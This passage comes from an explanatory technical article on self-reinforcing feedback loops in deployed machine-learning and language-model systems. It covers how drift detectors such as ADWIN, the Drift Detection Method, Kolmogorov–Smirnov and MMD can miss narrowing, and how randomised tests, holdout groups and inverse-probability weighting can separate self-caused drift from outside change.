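Even a clear bend would not establish the full loop, because a new version might change what people ask by answering differently, whether or not its developers trained it on recent conversations. The data record what people wrote about, and that can narrow without any change in what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". They propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

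Some experiments support parts of the loop. Qiu and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot (2024), which found that interaction between people and AI can amplify bias, and other studies in which AI assistance made people's opinions less diverse. But they point out that such experiments used artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, and that most research has measured only the influence of AI on people. A test of the whole loop would also need to retrain the model on what those people then said and show them its new answers. The studies of recommenders did not test the whole loop either.

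### Loops between training runs

A model with fixed weights encodes a given input the same way every time, so until it is retrained, its outputs can narrow what it perceives only by changing its later inputs. This can happen when it searches documents that contain its own writing, reads notes it saved earlier, or works repeatedly on its own text.

Suppose a company's assistant searches an internal wiki before it answers, and employees paste its answers back into the wiki. If the search is twice as likely to select a machine-written page as a human-written one, then a wiki that is 10 percent machine-written supplies 18 percent machine-written results. When half the wiki is machine-written, two thirds of the results are. If five machine-written pages repeat one early mistake, the assistant may treat them as five sources that agree, the same double counting as in the rent example.

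An agent's saved notes can have a similar effect even when the agent is the only one writing them. An assistant that books travel might try a hotel's website during a brief outage and note that the site does not accept bookings. It then reads the note before booking each trip and never tries the site again. This resembles the greedy system that abandoned the better option after one failure, except that the mistake is stored in the notes and the model itself has not changed.

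This kind of narrowing is easier to reverse than a loss in the model's weights. The company can change the search ranking as long as the human-written pages still exist, and the agent's owner can delete the note or let it expire. But someone has to suspect the mistake first, because nothing in the assistant's records contradicts it.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* studies a simpler loop, in which a fixed model repeatedly processes its own output. The paper distinguishes this from model collapse because no training takes place, and notes that sentence variety may even increase.

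When a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, the result depends on how it picks words. If it always picks the most probable word and its texts have a maximum length, it must eventually return to a text it has already produced and then repeat the same cycle. If it picks words at random and can reach any text from any other, it need not fall into a cycle, but after enough rounds its current text contains almost no information about the original. A document rewritten a thousand times could therefore keep changing after losing almost all the information it started with. Measuring the variety of the outputs would not detect this loss, so a test has to compare them with the original.

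The next training run can make any of these loops permanent. If developers train on the wiki or the agent's records, the next model may learn the mistake, and deleting the page or note will no longer remove it from the model.

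## Drift detectors and why narrowing can escape them

Many operators rely on drift detectors, programs that monitor a running model's data or errors and raise an alarm when either changes. Most of these detectors are designed to catch models that have begun to fail, so they can miss a narrowing loop that makes a model's results look better.

### Three things that can change

Most detectors assume a model that predicts an outcome *y* from inputs *x*. In the news example, *x* is a story's topic and *y* is whether a reader clicks on it. The data can change in three ways:

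- *Input drift* changes how often each kind of case arrives, P(x), but not what outcome to expect in each kind. Researchers also call it virtual drift or covariate shift.
- *Label shift* changes how common each outcome is, P(y), but not the inputs that go with it. In flu season more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms.
- *Real drift* changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x).

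The three can overlap. In flu season a cough is also more likely to mean flu, so the relation between cough and flu has changed too, as Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle note in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026).

Sport's rise from 25 to 91 percent of the news page is pure input drift, because the click rate for each topic stays the same. The health scare, which makes readers click on health stories more often, is real drift. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) recommends retraining after real drift, but reweighting the data or collecting more after input drift.

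### Watching for a rising error rate

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method, which needs only a record of whether each prediction was right.

1. After *i* cases, it calculates the error rate *p* and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. It stores the values of *p* and *s* from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. It issues a warning when p + s reaches the stored *p* plus two stored standard deviations.
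4. It signals drift at three standard deviations, and a new model then trains on the cases since the warning.

Suppose the error rate reaches its lowest value, 0.20, after 1,000 cases. The standard deviation is then 0.0126, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 0.225 and the drift signal when it reaches 0.238. If the model then starts getting 30 percent of cases wrong, the drift signal comes after about 360 more cases. If the same change happens after 10,000 cases, the signal takes about 880 more, because the longer record of earlier successes dilutes the new errors. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes this loss of sensitivity.

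The method works well on the problem it was designed for. Gama and colleagues found that it cut a neural network's final error rate from 49 percent to 2 percent on an artificial task whose rule reversed partway through.

In the news example, the natural error to count is a story that a reader sees but doesn't click on. This error rate falls from 71.5 percent at the start to about 70.2 percent after 50 rounds, so the detector records a series of new lows and raises no alarm. Such monitors are meant to work this way. Iovine and colleagues treat drift detection as one-sided, meaning that improvements should not trigger alarms.

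Narrowing also makes it harder to notice real drift that happens later. Suppose readers tire of health news, and their click rate on health stories falls from 28 to 20 percent. If health stories fill a quarter of the page, the overall click rate falls by 2 percentage points, but if they fill 3 percent, it falls by about 0.2 points. Since random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, detecting the smaller fall takes about 75 times as many cases.

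### Windows that set their own length

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the problem of the long record. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine how much of the past to keep. The detector stores a window of recent values, such as errors, and considers different ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it signals a change and discards the older part. In the basic version the threshold is

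√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. With δ at 0.01, detecting a rise in the error rate from 20 to 30 percent requires about 1,400 cases on each side of the split.

Unlike the Drift Detection Method, ADWIN also responds to improvements. If the news page jumped straight from its starting mix to that of round 50, ADWIN could detect the rise in clicks with about 100,000 displayed stories on each side of the jump. A large site would soon have that many, but the alarm would show only that clicks had risen, which its editors would probably welcome. For detecting narrowing, the choice of what to monitor matters much more than the choice of method. If ADWIN monitored whether each story was about sport instead of whether it was clicked, fewer than 25 stories on each side would be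 enough.

### Comparing two samples

A third family of detectors compares recent data with a reference sample. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that these detectors need no labels and can detect changes that do not immediately affect a model's performance. These detectors are also more prone to false alarms.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples on one numerical feature at a time. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 items in each sample, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5 percent level. If the feature is whether a story is about sport, the gap between round 0 and round 50 is 66 points.

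Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can compare many features at once. It uses a measure of similarity between two items, called a kernel, and calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't. Two random stories from round 0 match 25 percent of the time, two from round 50 match 84 percent of the time, and a story from round 0 matches one from round 50 25 percent of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.25 + 0.84 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.59. It would be zero if the two rounds had the same mix of topics.

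With images or text, detectors usually apply these tests to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode each item. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared MMD on embeddings with separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each dimension, which used a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. Embeddings can reveal changes that nobody has defined a category for, such as a shift towards angrier sports stories.

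### Counting the topics that remain

These tests can show that the topic mix has changed, but not that it has become less varied. The *effective number* of topics measures variety directly. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the topics' shares of the page, the same formula used for effective rank.

| Rounds | Overall click rate | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5% | 4.0 |
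| 10 | 28.8% | 3.8 |
| 20 | 29.1% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 29.8% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 30.0% | 1.02 |

The effective number depends on whose exposure is counted. If a service shows each of four equal groups only one topic, different for each group, the number is 4 for the whole log and 1 for every reader. The number also depends on the categories, and it gives no extra weight to rare but important ones. If a medical data set has 100 equally common diagnoses and loses one, the number falls only from 100 to 99, even if the lost diagnosis is the most dangerous.

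### References that move with the drift

A drift detector that compares new data with an earlier sample can miss slow narrowing if that sample also moves forward over time. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes fixed windows, which keep the same sample until someone resets them, and sliding windows, which move forward as new data arrive.

Suppose the news service displays 1,000 stories per round and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to sport's share. If it compares each round with the one before, the largest true change between rounds is 1.7 percentage points, and the test has less than a 3 percent chance of raising an alarm in any given round, even though sport eventually takes over the page. If the service instead compares each round with round 0, the gap reaches 10 points by round 7, and the test almost certainly detects it.

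Resetting the reference after each alarm brings back part of the problem. In the same example, the service would get about ten alarms in 50 rounds, each for a shift of six or seven points. An engineer who checked them one at a time might dismiss them all, because no single comparison would show the full 66-point change. Oda's monitor resets its reference after each alarm, and ADWIN does something similar when it discards the older part of its window.

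### Features that have lost the distinction

A test on embeddings can detect only differences that the embeddings preserve. The news service encodes chess and football identically, as sport. If chess disappears from the page, every sports story still has a similarity of 1 to every other, so MMD² between the sports stories before and after the change is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

During the loop, a learned representation can lose distinctions that no longer help the model predict. If a detector then encodes the old and new samples with the latest model, it may find no difference because the model now represents the cases that disappeared in the same way as those that remain. Storing the old embeddings does not solve this, because they come from a different version of the model and might differ from the new ones even if the data had not changed. It is safer to keep the original items and encode both samples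 with a separate, fixed model, but that model also misses some distinctions.

Another way to miss a loss is to look for unfamiliar inputs. When a loop narrows the data, everything that remains is familiar.

### Test data from the same loop

Engineers normally test a model on data they have kept out of training. If those data come from the same log as the training data, they have the same gaps. Suppose the health scare has raised the click rate for health stories to 35 percent, but the model still predicts 28 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of stories on each topic, this mistake adds 0.0012 to the average squared error. On a test set drawn from the log at round 50, it adds only 0.00014, and it adds nothing if the service has stopped showing health stories.

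Oda's monitor, which is designed to separate input drift from real drift, can also fail here. It measures how far the inputs have moved on a scale from 0 to 0.69, where 0.69 means that the old and new data do not overlap. Above about 0.62, it reports that the two samples are too different to tell whether the relation has changed. A news page that goes from an even mix of four topics to sport alone scores only 0.38, because sport appears in both samples. The monitor would probably report input drift with an unchanged relation, although it has no recent data on the other three topics.

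The recommended response, keeping the deployed model after input drift, could then make matters worse. In Oda's experiments, this policy saved 2,000 labels with almost no loss of accuracy, but the data streams did not depend on the model's choices. In the news service, keeping the model would also keep the page that prevents it from learning about health.

### How detectors perform in benchmarks

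Benchmarks do not test self-caused narrowing directly, but one includes a close equivalent, *feature filtering*. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) added artificial drift to seven real data sets and tested 14 detectors. For feature filtering, they chose one numerical feature at random and, after a certain point, removed every case in which that feature was above its earlier median.

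The table gives results for four detectors. Recall is roughly the share of drifts that a detector caught in time, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Detector | What it monitors | Recall, sudden filtering | Recall, gradual filtering | Precision, gradual filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Errors | 40% | 24% | 7% |
| Drift Detection Method | Errors | 23% | 89% | 7% |
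| STEPD | Errors | 36% | 19% | 11% |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The Drift Detection Method caught most gradual changes only because it raised so many alarms, more than 90% of them false. The result for ABCD(X) is more surprising because this detector monitors inputs, which filtering changes. It was nearly perfect when the researchers reordered the features. A likely reason is that it compresses and reconstructs each input and checks whether the reconstructions get worse, which would happen with reordered features but not with filtered inputs. The benchmark assumes that the correct label arrives immediately after each prediction, so detectors that monitor errors may do worse in practice.

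A lower alarm threshold speeds up detection but produces more false alarms. This trade-off also depends heavily on the model whose errors the detector monitors. Iovine and colleagues ran the same detectors on one artificial stream with gradual drift, using three standard learners.

| Learner | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Average delay, in cases | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
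| Naive Bayes | Drift Detection Method | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | Drift Detection Method | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | Drift Detection Method | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

The delays cover only the drifts that a detector caught, so the 358 in the last row looks better than it is. Across the full benchmark of ten detectors and 16 data sets, no detector was best on every measure, and gradual drift was generally harder to detect than sudden drift.

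Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with a fixed reference. The population stability index, a common industry measure that compares histograms, raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200. MMD raised few false alarms but, with its default kernel, also missed nearly all the real changes, which affected a single feature. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best overall, with false alarms on less than half a day per month. That figure should be treated with caution, because 14 separate tests a day at the 5 percent level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days if the features are independent, yet Singh reports the same low counts with and without a correction for multiple tests.

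### Drift in language-model systems

A language-model service has more parts that can change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the feedback loop with users and the rules for refusing requests. There is often no correct answer to compare an output with, so the service may have no error rate to monitor.

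*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 followed instructions differently and had changed its coding style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alarm had gone off. The paper concludes that detecting such changes requires monitoring the distribution of outputs, for example their length and similarity to earlier ones.

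*You've Changed* (2025) collects a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts at different times and compares features such as word count and the share of long words. This can reveal that a provider has replaced or altered the model, but not that the questions or documents reaching it have narrowed. If a company's assistant searches a wiki full of its own earlier answers, the test prompts need to go through the whole assistant, including the search, not just the model.

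Another approach uses a small number of human labels to estimate how often the model is wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements these labels with another model's judgments. In one test, questions that the monitored model could not answer began to arrive at step 200, and the average time to alarm was about 500 steps. Narrowing would be harder to catch this way, because a model that receives only familiar questions may make fewer mistakes.

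### What an outside reference set adds

A fixed reference set from outside the loop addresses several of these blind spots. Suppose the news service had recruited a panel of readers elsewhere before launch and recorded their reactions to 1,000 stories on each topic. These records would still include health after the service dropped it. Engineers could use them to test the model's predictions on every topic and to check whether its embeddings still separate groups of stories that readers respond to differently.

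But the set also goes out of date. After the health scare, the panel's old click rate of 28 percent is wrong, so a model that correctly predicts 35 percent would appear to have got worse. The service cannot tell from the old records whether the model or the world has changed. To find out, it needs to show new stories to a new panel recruited in the same way and compare the two sets of reactions. If it refreshes the set from its own log instead, the set will have the same gaps it was meant to reveal. Even a new panel is not fully independent if its members already get most of their news from the service.

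The old panel is therefore useful as a record of what the service once covered, and the new one for showing what people want now. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* raises the related concern that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for systems that keep learning, because some change is expected.

### Does less variety mean more harm?

When the effective number of topics falls from 4 to 1.5, readers are not necessarily worse off. To validate a measure of variety, researchers would have to show that it predicts a separately measured harm, such as missed diagnoses or less informed readers.

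The chest X-ray study by He and colleagues comes closest to connecting a measure of variety with a clinically important error. As the generated X-ray reports lost variety, more of them gave false reassurance about serious disease. However, the loop was simulated, without patients, and the same repeated retraining caused both changes. Vocabulary size failed as a measure in the same study because it grew while the glaucoma records lost important terms.

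The evidence for recommenders is weaker still. In the test with beauty products, when fewer different items appeared at the top of people's lists, recommendations were also worse for users with less popular tastes, but the test used stored data and did not measure harm to users. The partisan balance of a feed predicts polarisation poorly, since large changes in what people saw usually had little effect on their attitudes.

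*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a monitoring system for language models in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The system tracks structured summaries of queries instead of their text, and some of what it tracks is related to user satisfaction. The paper leaves the connection between what the system tracks and measures of quality in live use for future work. Satisfaction is also an uncertain guide to harm from narrowing, because people can't easily notice the absence of something they were never shown.

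## Testing whether a system causes its own drift

Suppose the click rate for health stories on the news service falls from 28 to 20 percent. Readers may have tired of health news, or the service may have caused the fall by moving health stories to the bottom of the page, where fewer people notice them. The log looks the same either way, and a drift detector would detect the fall but not its cause.

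When the click rate on health stories falls, engineers usually retrain the model, so they need to know what caused the fall. If readers have tired of health news, the retrained model's lower estimate of their interest is correct. If the stories got fewer clicks because the model had placed them lower on the page, the retrained model ranks them lower still, and their click rate falls again.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a hospital model that predicts which patients will need readmission within 30 days. Doctors book follow-up appointments for the patients it rates as high-risk. If the appointments work, a model retrained on the records might rate similar patients as low-risk, and the appointments would stop, like the help in the earlier school example.

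Retraining can keep a model accurate even when the model causes the drift. Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, simulated credit applicants whose features shift in response to a lender's model. A model retrained after every shift stayed at 72 percent accuracy for ten rounds, while the original model fell from 72 to 63 percent without retraining. But retraining also changed the drift, and the applicants' features ended up about 18 percent further from their starting point than they did under the original model. The simulated lender learned every applicant's true outcome, which a real lender would not.

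### Why records alone cannot identify the cause

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 10 percent of applicants with small debts will default and 20 percent of those with large debts. The lender charges the second group more interest, and the default rates turn out to be exactly 10 and 20 percent. Large debts may make people default more often, or the extra interest may cause the whole difference. More records of the same kind would not help the lender tell which, because nobody with large debts ever gets the lower interest rate.

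In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that for any model that always gives the same prediction for the same features, the records cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction without further assumptions.

Installing a new model produces some variation, but other things may change at the same time. If the lender starts charging everyone the low rate and defaults fall, an economic recovery that month could also be the cause.

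Switching models can also look like outside drift. Suppose a person's chance of default moves by half a percentage point for each point the prediction moves. If a new model's predictions differ from the old ones by 10 points, default rates move by 5 points, and a forecast that was exactly right before the switch is now 5 points off. A detector would report real drift even though neither the applicants nor the economy had changed.

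Knowing the type of drift doesn't reveal its cause either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a model can change the inputs it receives or the relation between inputs and outcomes. Outside events can also change either one, so a monitor like Oda's, which distinguishes these two types of drift, can't identify what caused them. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found that artificial drifts with different causal origins leave different patterns in the data. But even if a pattern shows that the outcome mechanism changed, engineers still have to find out whether their model changed it.

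Engineers also cannot find the cause by retraining and seeing whether accuracy improves. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) points out that an improvement does not even prove that drift occurred. Successive cases often resemble each other, so a model may do better simply because its training data are more recent.

### How the CheckerBoard test works

Finding the cause of drift requires deliberately varying the system's predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, for models that sort cases into two classes.

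1. Choose one numerical feature and split its range into groups of equal width.
2. Replace the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, in which every case in a group gets the same prediction and neighbouring groups get opposite ones.
3. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, swap the predictions. Keep swapping after every trial.
4. In each trial, compare an early window of cases with a late one. Among cases that received a given prediction, calculate how much the share of correct predictions changed, and how much the share of wrong ones changed.
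5. After all the trials, compare the two sets of changes with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be larger than those in the other.

The swaps distinguish the two causes. If predictions attract more cases of the kind they predict, the growth moves to a different group after each swap. Drift from outside causes continues regardless of the swaps.

Suppose a lender groups applicants by high or low income. In trial 1, it predicts that everyone with a high income will repay and approves them all. In trial 2, it approves everyone with a low income instead. The table compares a feedback loop, in which borrowers who repay recommend the lender to similar people, with an outside change that steadily improves high earners' finances and worsens low earners'.

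| Cause | Trial | Group approved | Share who repay, early | Share who repay, late | Change in correct predictions | Change in wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | High income | 50% | 60% | +10 | −10 |
| Loop | 2 | Low income | 50% | 58% | +8 | −8 |
| Outside drift | 1 | High income | 50% | 60% | +10 | −10 |
| Outside drift | 2 | Low income | 42% | 34% | −8 | +8 |

In trial 1, the predictions become more accurate whether the loop or outside drift is the cause. After the swap, they become more accurate again if the cause is the loop, but less accurate if it is outside drift. Two trials are weak evidence because two random changes go in the same direction half the time, so the method needs many swaps.

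The lender can run this check on the prediction "will repay" because it sees whether approved applicants repay. To check "will default", it would need to know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### How well the test detects simulated loops

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on artificial data streams made up of clusters of similar cases. Each cluster has a weight that determines how often its cases appear. When a prediction matches a cluster's class, the cluster's weight rises by σ, a fixed amount that sets the strength of the loop. They did 50 runs per setting, each with 100,000 cases, normally split into 100 trials of 1,000.

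The main experiments used loops that affected both classes. The table shows how often the method reported self-caused drift in two further experiments. In one, the loop affected only one class. In the other, the loop was self-defeating, meaning that a matching prediction made similar cases rarer.

| Loop strength (σ) | Loop in one class | Self-defeating loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 10% | 10% |
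| 0.0001 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 94% |

At the weakest setting, the method reported a loop no more often than when there was no loop. The starting weights in these two experiments add up to about 10, so 1,000 cases at this strength change the total by at most 1 percent, which is too little to detect in windows of 100 cases.

In runs without a loop, the rate of false detections ranged from 0 to 20 percent across the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but their significance threshold of 0.01 should produce false detections in only about 1 percent of tests. The rate is probably higher partly because the two sets of changes mirror each other, as in the lending example, while the Mann–Whitney test assumes that they are independent. With many trials, this mirroring alone would raise the rate to about 7 percent for each class.

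Longer trials made detection more likely because they gave the loop more time to develop before the next swap. Even with 2,500 cases per trial, detection declined for strengths below 0.001.

An organisation would probably want its own model to keep handling most cases during the test. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore sent a random share of cases to a simple deployed model that predicted class 1 whenever the feature was above zero.

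| Share of cases sent to the deployed model | Loops detected with two groups | Loops detected with four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 71% | 2% | 0% |
| 99% | 2% | 0% |

Detection collapsed because the deployed model quickly pushed the stream into a stable state, leaving no drift to detect. When the deployed model predicted at random, it could handle up to 75 percent of cases before detection fell much. The researchers suggest starting with checkerboard predictions alone and gradually moving cases to the model. It may be too late to do this for a service whose recommender has run for years, since its loop may have already settled.

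### Outside drift and borrowed data sets

To test whether outside drift would interfere with the method, Gower-Winter and colleagues moved all the clusters to random new positions at intervals. This caused few false detections. Real loops became much harder to detect only when the moves were more frequent than the swaps. The method also worked well when the clusters moved slowly and continuously.

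The test can still go wrong if a cluster moves from one group to another during a trial, because the move may look like the effect of a loop or hide one. A single move affects only one trial in 100. Moves that happen in step with the swaps are a greater danger, such as those that follow a fortnightly pay cycle when the test swaps predictions every week.

The researchers also compared the method with two ordinary detectors. ADWIN was better at detecting drift when the deployed model was driving a loop, but it could not have distinguished this drift from drift with an outside cause. The Drift Detection Method missed the loops entirely, for the same reason it misses the narrowing of the news page.

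No real data set with known self-caused drift was available, so Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial loops to three existing ones.

| Data set | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water quality | 3,276 | Near-perfect detection except at the weakest strength |
| Loan approvals | 4,269 | Near-perfect detection except at the weakest strength |
| Credit-card fraud | 284,807 | No loop detected in both classes at any strength |

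These loops were probably much easier to detect than those in the artificial streams. The starting weights added up to 1, compared with 100 or more in the main artificial streams, so the same σ changed the data far more quickly. The test failed on the fraud data because only 0.172 percent of the records are fraudulent, so 84 percent of windows of 100 cases contain no fraud. Yet criminals are likely to respond to a fraud detection model's decisions.

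### The cost of arbitrary predictions

On data with equal numbers in each class, a prediction based only on the checkerboard is right about half the time. A music service could probably tolerate that error rate for a while. But a hospital would have to treat everyone on one side of an age limit as low-risk for one trial, and everyone on the other side as low-risk for the next. A police force would have to choose patrol areas by an equally arbitrary rule. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires deliberate mistakes and that some fields will need a different method.

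The test can also take a long time. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would need more than five years to collect 100,000 cases.

Feng and colleagues examined a less drastic option, in which a hospital assigns follow-up appointments partly at random but still favours the treatment the model recommends. The analysis weights each patient by the inverse of their chance of receiving the treatment they got. This corrects for the model's influence on treatment, so any remaining fall in accuracy points to some other change.

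In simulations, randomising sped up the detection of changes that affected patients with follow-up appointments, but slowed it for changes that affected those without. Doctors chose no follow-up more often without randomising, so randomising reduced the data on that option. A method that needs no randomising worked about as well with ordinary records. It checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme compared with the outcomes of patients who received the same treatment. But it is valid only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

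### Assigning predictions at random before release

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) offers a simpler test that an organisation can run before training a model. The organisation randomly assigns each case one of two predictions, acts on those predictions, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the predictions.

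The number of cases each group needs is roughly

3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²)

where *s* is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. If 10 percent of borrowers default after one prediction and 15 percent after the other, each group needs about 340 people. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, each needs about 7,200. Even then the test finds the effect only about half the time, and finding it 80 percent of the time takes about twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects that are too small to detect with the cases available.

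They tried the test on records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 men's records.

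This brings the research closer to a field test, but a position on a page is not really a prediction, and the site collected the data for another purpose. Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no data set collected to study whether predictions change outcomes.

CheckerBoard tests for changes in which cases arrive, as in the sampling loops that Pagan and colleagues describe, while the newer method tests for changes in what happens to each case, as in their outcome loops. The newer method can miss a loop whose effects cancel out, for instance if a prediction encourages some students and discourages others. It also requires outcomes that arrive soon enough to be useful, and loan defaults may not.

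### Holdout groups and staggered releases

Organisations can often avoid making arbitrary predictions by withholding the model from a randomly chosen *holdout group*. The news service could give some readers a page with equal numbers of stories on each topic, in random order. If the click rate for health stories fell from 28 to 26 percent in the holdout group and from 28 to 20 percent among other readers, outside drift would explain about 2 points of the 8-point fall among the other readers, and the ranking about 6. In medicine, a holdout group could receive the usual care without the model's advice, which is easier to justify than care based on a deliberately arbitrary prediction.

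The model can still affect a holdout group indirectly. If people in the group hear about stories from friends who use the ranked page, their habits may change too, and the comparison will then underestimate the drift the system causes. Assigning whole cities instead of individual readers reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

The comparison also does not show what retraining contributes. To find out, the service could adapt the earlier two-model test for lost distinctions. It would give two random groups of readers separate models, then retrain one model on clicks from pages it had ranked and the other on clicks from randomly ordered pages.

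In a *staggered release*, everyone eventually gets the model, but at different times. Suppose a company introduces a new ranking in ten randomly chosen cities in January and in ten others in March. If health clicks fall in the first ten cities in January and in the others only in March, the ranking is the likely cause. If they fall everywhere in January, something else is probably the cause. Qiu and colleagues had no such random order in their study of ChatGPT users, so they had to rely on changes in trend at release dates.

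Staggering the rollout across cities is useful when an organisation cannot install a model everywhere at once anyway. But the comparison between cities with and without the model ends when the last city gets it, so detecting a loop that takes years to develop requires a permanent holdout group.

### Finding the cause without an experiment

Sometimes an organisation's rules create a natural experiment. If a bank rejects everyone with a predicted default risk above 20 percent, applicants at 19.9 and 20.1 percent are almost identical but receive different decisions. A jump in a later outcome at the cutoff, such as bankruptcy, is evidence that the decision caused it. The study of Wisconsin schools that found a jump in graduation rates used this kind of comparison. But this method directly measures the effect only near the cutoff, and people at much higher or lower risk may respond differently.

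Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify other situations that can reveal whether predictions influence outcomes. Some organisations add random noise to predictions to protect privacy, which gives similar people slightly different predictions. A model may also be more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose default risk would normally rise in a straight line with debt, but the predictions follow a curve. A matching curve in the actual defaults then suggests that the predictions influenced them, provided we know that the line would otherwise have been straight. All these methods require stored predictions as well as outcomes, and many data sets contain only the outcomes.

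Another approach is to check whether the conditions for a loop exist. Veprikov and colleagues report that Khritankov (2023) proved that certain conditions are sufficient for a self-reinforcing loop and gave a procedure for estimating them in practice. They say such loops arise when people use predictions often and follow them closely. A house-price service might therefore record how many sellers look up its estimate and how close their asking prices are to it.

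These measurements could warn of a loop without making anyone's predictions worse, but they do not show that the loop caused a particular change. Asking prices may also be close to the estimate either because sellers followed it or because it was good. The service could test whether sellers follow its estimate by hiding it from a random group of them and checking whether their asking prices are further from it than other sellers' prices are.

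## Keeping outside information in the loop

If a detector shows that health stories have nearly vanished from the news page, the service still needs better information about them. It can learn more from the few clicks it has or collect new evidence.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being shown

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training, without changing what the service shows. Engineers weight each record by 1 divided by the probability that the service would show the item to that user. A click on an item shown with probability 0.02 counts 50 times, because on average the service showed the item on only one in 50 such occasions.

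Dividing clicks by displays was enough in the original news example because the service showed each topic equally often to everyone. Suppose it instead shows a health story mostly to readers it predicts will be interested.

| Readers | Number | Chance of seeing the story | Click rate if shown | Expected clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5,000 | 0.5 | 40% | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
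| Others | 5,000 | 0.02 | 16% | 16 | 50 | 800 |

Dividing clicks by displays gives a click rate of 39 percent, because nearly all the displays went to keen readers. The weighted clicks add up to 2,800, or 28 percent of the 10,000 readers, which is the correct average.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. One extra click from a less keen reader moves it by half a percentage point. Its standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 0.4 if every reader had seen the story. Engineers can reduce the noise by capping the weights. With a cap of 10, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, but the average estimate falls to 21.6 percent, so some of the bias returns.

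Reweighting can't recover people's interest in items the service never shows them. If the service stops showing health stories to the less keen readers, it has no clicks from them to weight, and the formula gives 20 percent with no sign that half the readers are missing. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked items has this problem with everything else in its catalogue. Reweighting also can't undo a change in people's tastes. If a listener came to love a song because the service kept playing it, a correctly weighted click still reflects the service's influence.

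Ensign and colleagues' correction for crime records has the same limit, because it works only if officers sometimes visit every region.

### Reserving places for exploration

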